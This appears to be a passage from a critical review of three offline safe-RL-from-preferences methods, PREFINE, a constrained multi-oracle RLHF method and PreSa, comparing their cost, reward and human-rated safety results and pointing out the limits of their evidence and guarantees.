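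PREFINE, by Verma and colleagues, starts with a policy that does its task well but often breaks the safety limit. It uses 100 recorded safe trajectories and 20 unsafe ones. In each recorded state, it compares the recorded action with one the current policy would take. Training makes the safe recorded actions more likely and the unsafe ones less likely. An imitation term preserves the policy's ability to do the task.

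Verma and colleagues tested PREFINE on 12 simulated tasks, with costs scaled so that the limit is 1. The average cost fell from 5.65 to 0.36, and only one task, driving a car in a circle, stayed over the limit, at 1.23. The average reward also fell, from 0.87 to 0.65, although they write that PREFINE keeps the original performance. The "preferences" came from recorded costs, so this test provides little evidence about learning from people. The method also needs those 20 unsafe recordings, so unsafe behavior must already have occurred 20 times before it can be used.

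In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) look for the policy that one group of people most prefers, subject to a minimum average score for another group. They use recorded comparisons from both groups and keep the policy close to a reference policy. The best policy then has a known formula with one unknown number, the weight on the second group's preferences, which makes the search simple. A cautious version of the method raises the required minimum by the largest plausible estimation error. With high probability, it either returns a policy that meets the original minimum on average or reports that it can't certify one.

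The minimum has to come from a source other than comparisons, because adding 10 points to every answer's score leaves all comparisons unchanged but can turn a failing policy into a passing one. Latham and Moharrami suggest that a designer could instead require an improvement over the reference policy, which comparisons can measure.

They tested the basic version on about 74,000 pairs of answers labeled for safety and helpfulness. They maximized safety while requiring a minimum level of helpfulness, the reverse of Safe RLHF. The estimated shortfall in helpfulness fell from 0.2394 to 0.0006, and to zero on separate test data. But they measured the result with the same fitted scores that guided training, so the test doesn't show that people would find the chosen answers better.

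Their guarantee would also be useless at this scale. It depends on a limit on the size of the score weights, and the fitted weights had a length of about 116. A limit that large puts a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰ in the error bound, so the cautious version would never certify a policy.

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025; short version at AAMAS 2026) uses comparisons of how well the agent does its task and a "safe" or "unsafe" label for each piece of recorded behaviour. Its method, PreSa, trains the policy directly, without reward and cost models, because errors in such models can build up over long tasks. The policy learns to favour the preferred behaviour, on the condition that it also makes safe recordings likely and unsafe ones unlikely. An adjustable penalty weight enforces this condition. The weight may swing during training,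 as it does in Safe RLHF, but this does no harm because the agent isn't acting.

With program-generated feedback on 10,000 pairs, PreSa kept cost below the limit in 14 of the 17 simulated tasks for which the paper lists results. A version of Safe RLHF adapted to these tasks did so in 4, although it often earned more reward.

Gong and colleagues also prove that PreSa's safety score on the recordings is close to its score on new recordings of the same kind. But the finished policy may reach situations that the recordings don't cover, so the proof doesn't establish their conclusion that a policy which looks safe in the data will stay safe in use.

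Of the three teams, only Gong and colleagues collected new human judgements for their tests. People compared and labelled simulated drives through an intersection and a U-turn, then judged the trained policies without knowing which method had produced them. They rated 85% of PreSa's drives as safe, compared with 77% for a policy trained only on people's overall preferences and 63% for the adapted Safe RLHF. PreSa's lead over the preference-only policy could easily be due to chance, because the test used ten drives per method from each of three training runs. The other 15% of PreSa's drives were unsafe, and nobody could have known that before running the finished policy.
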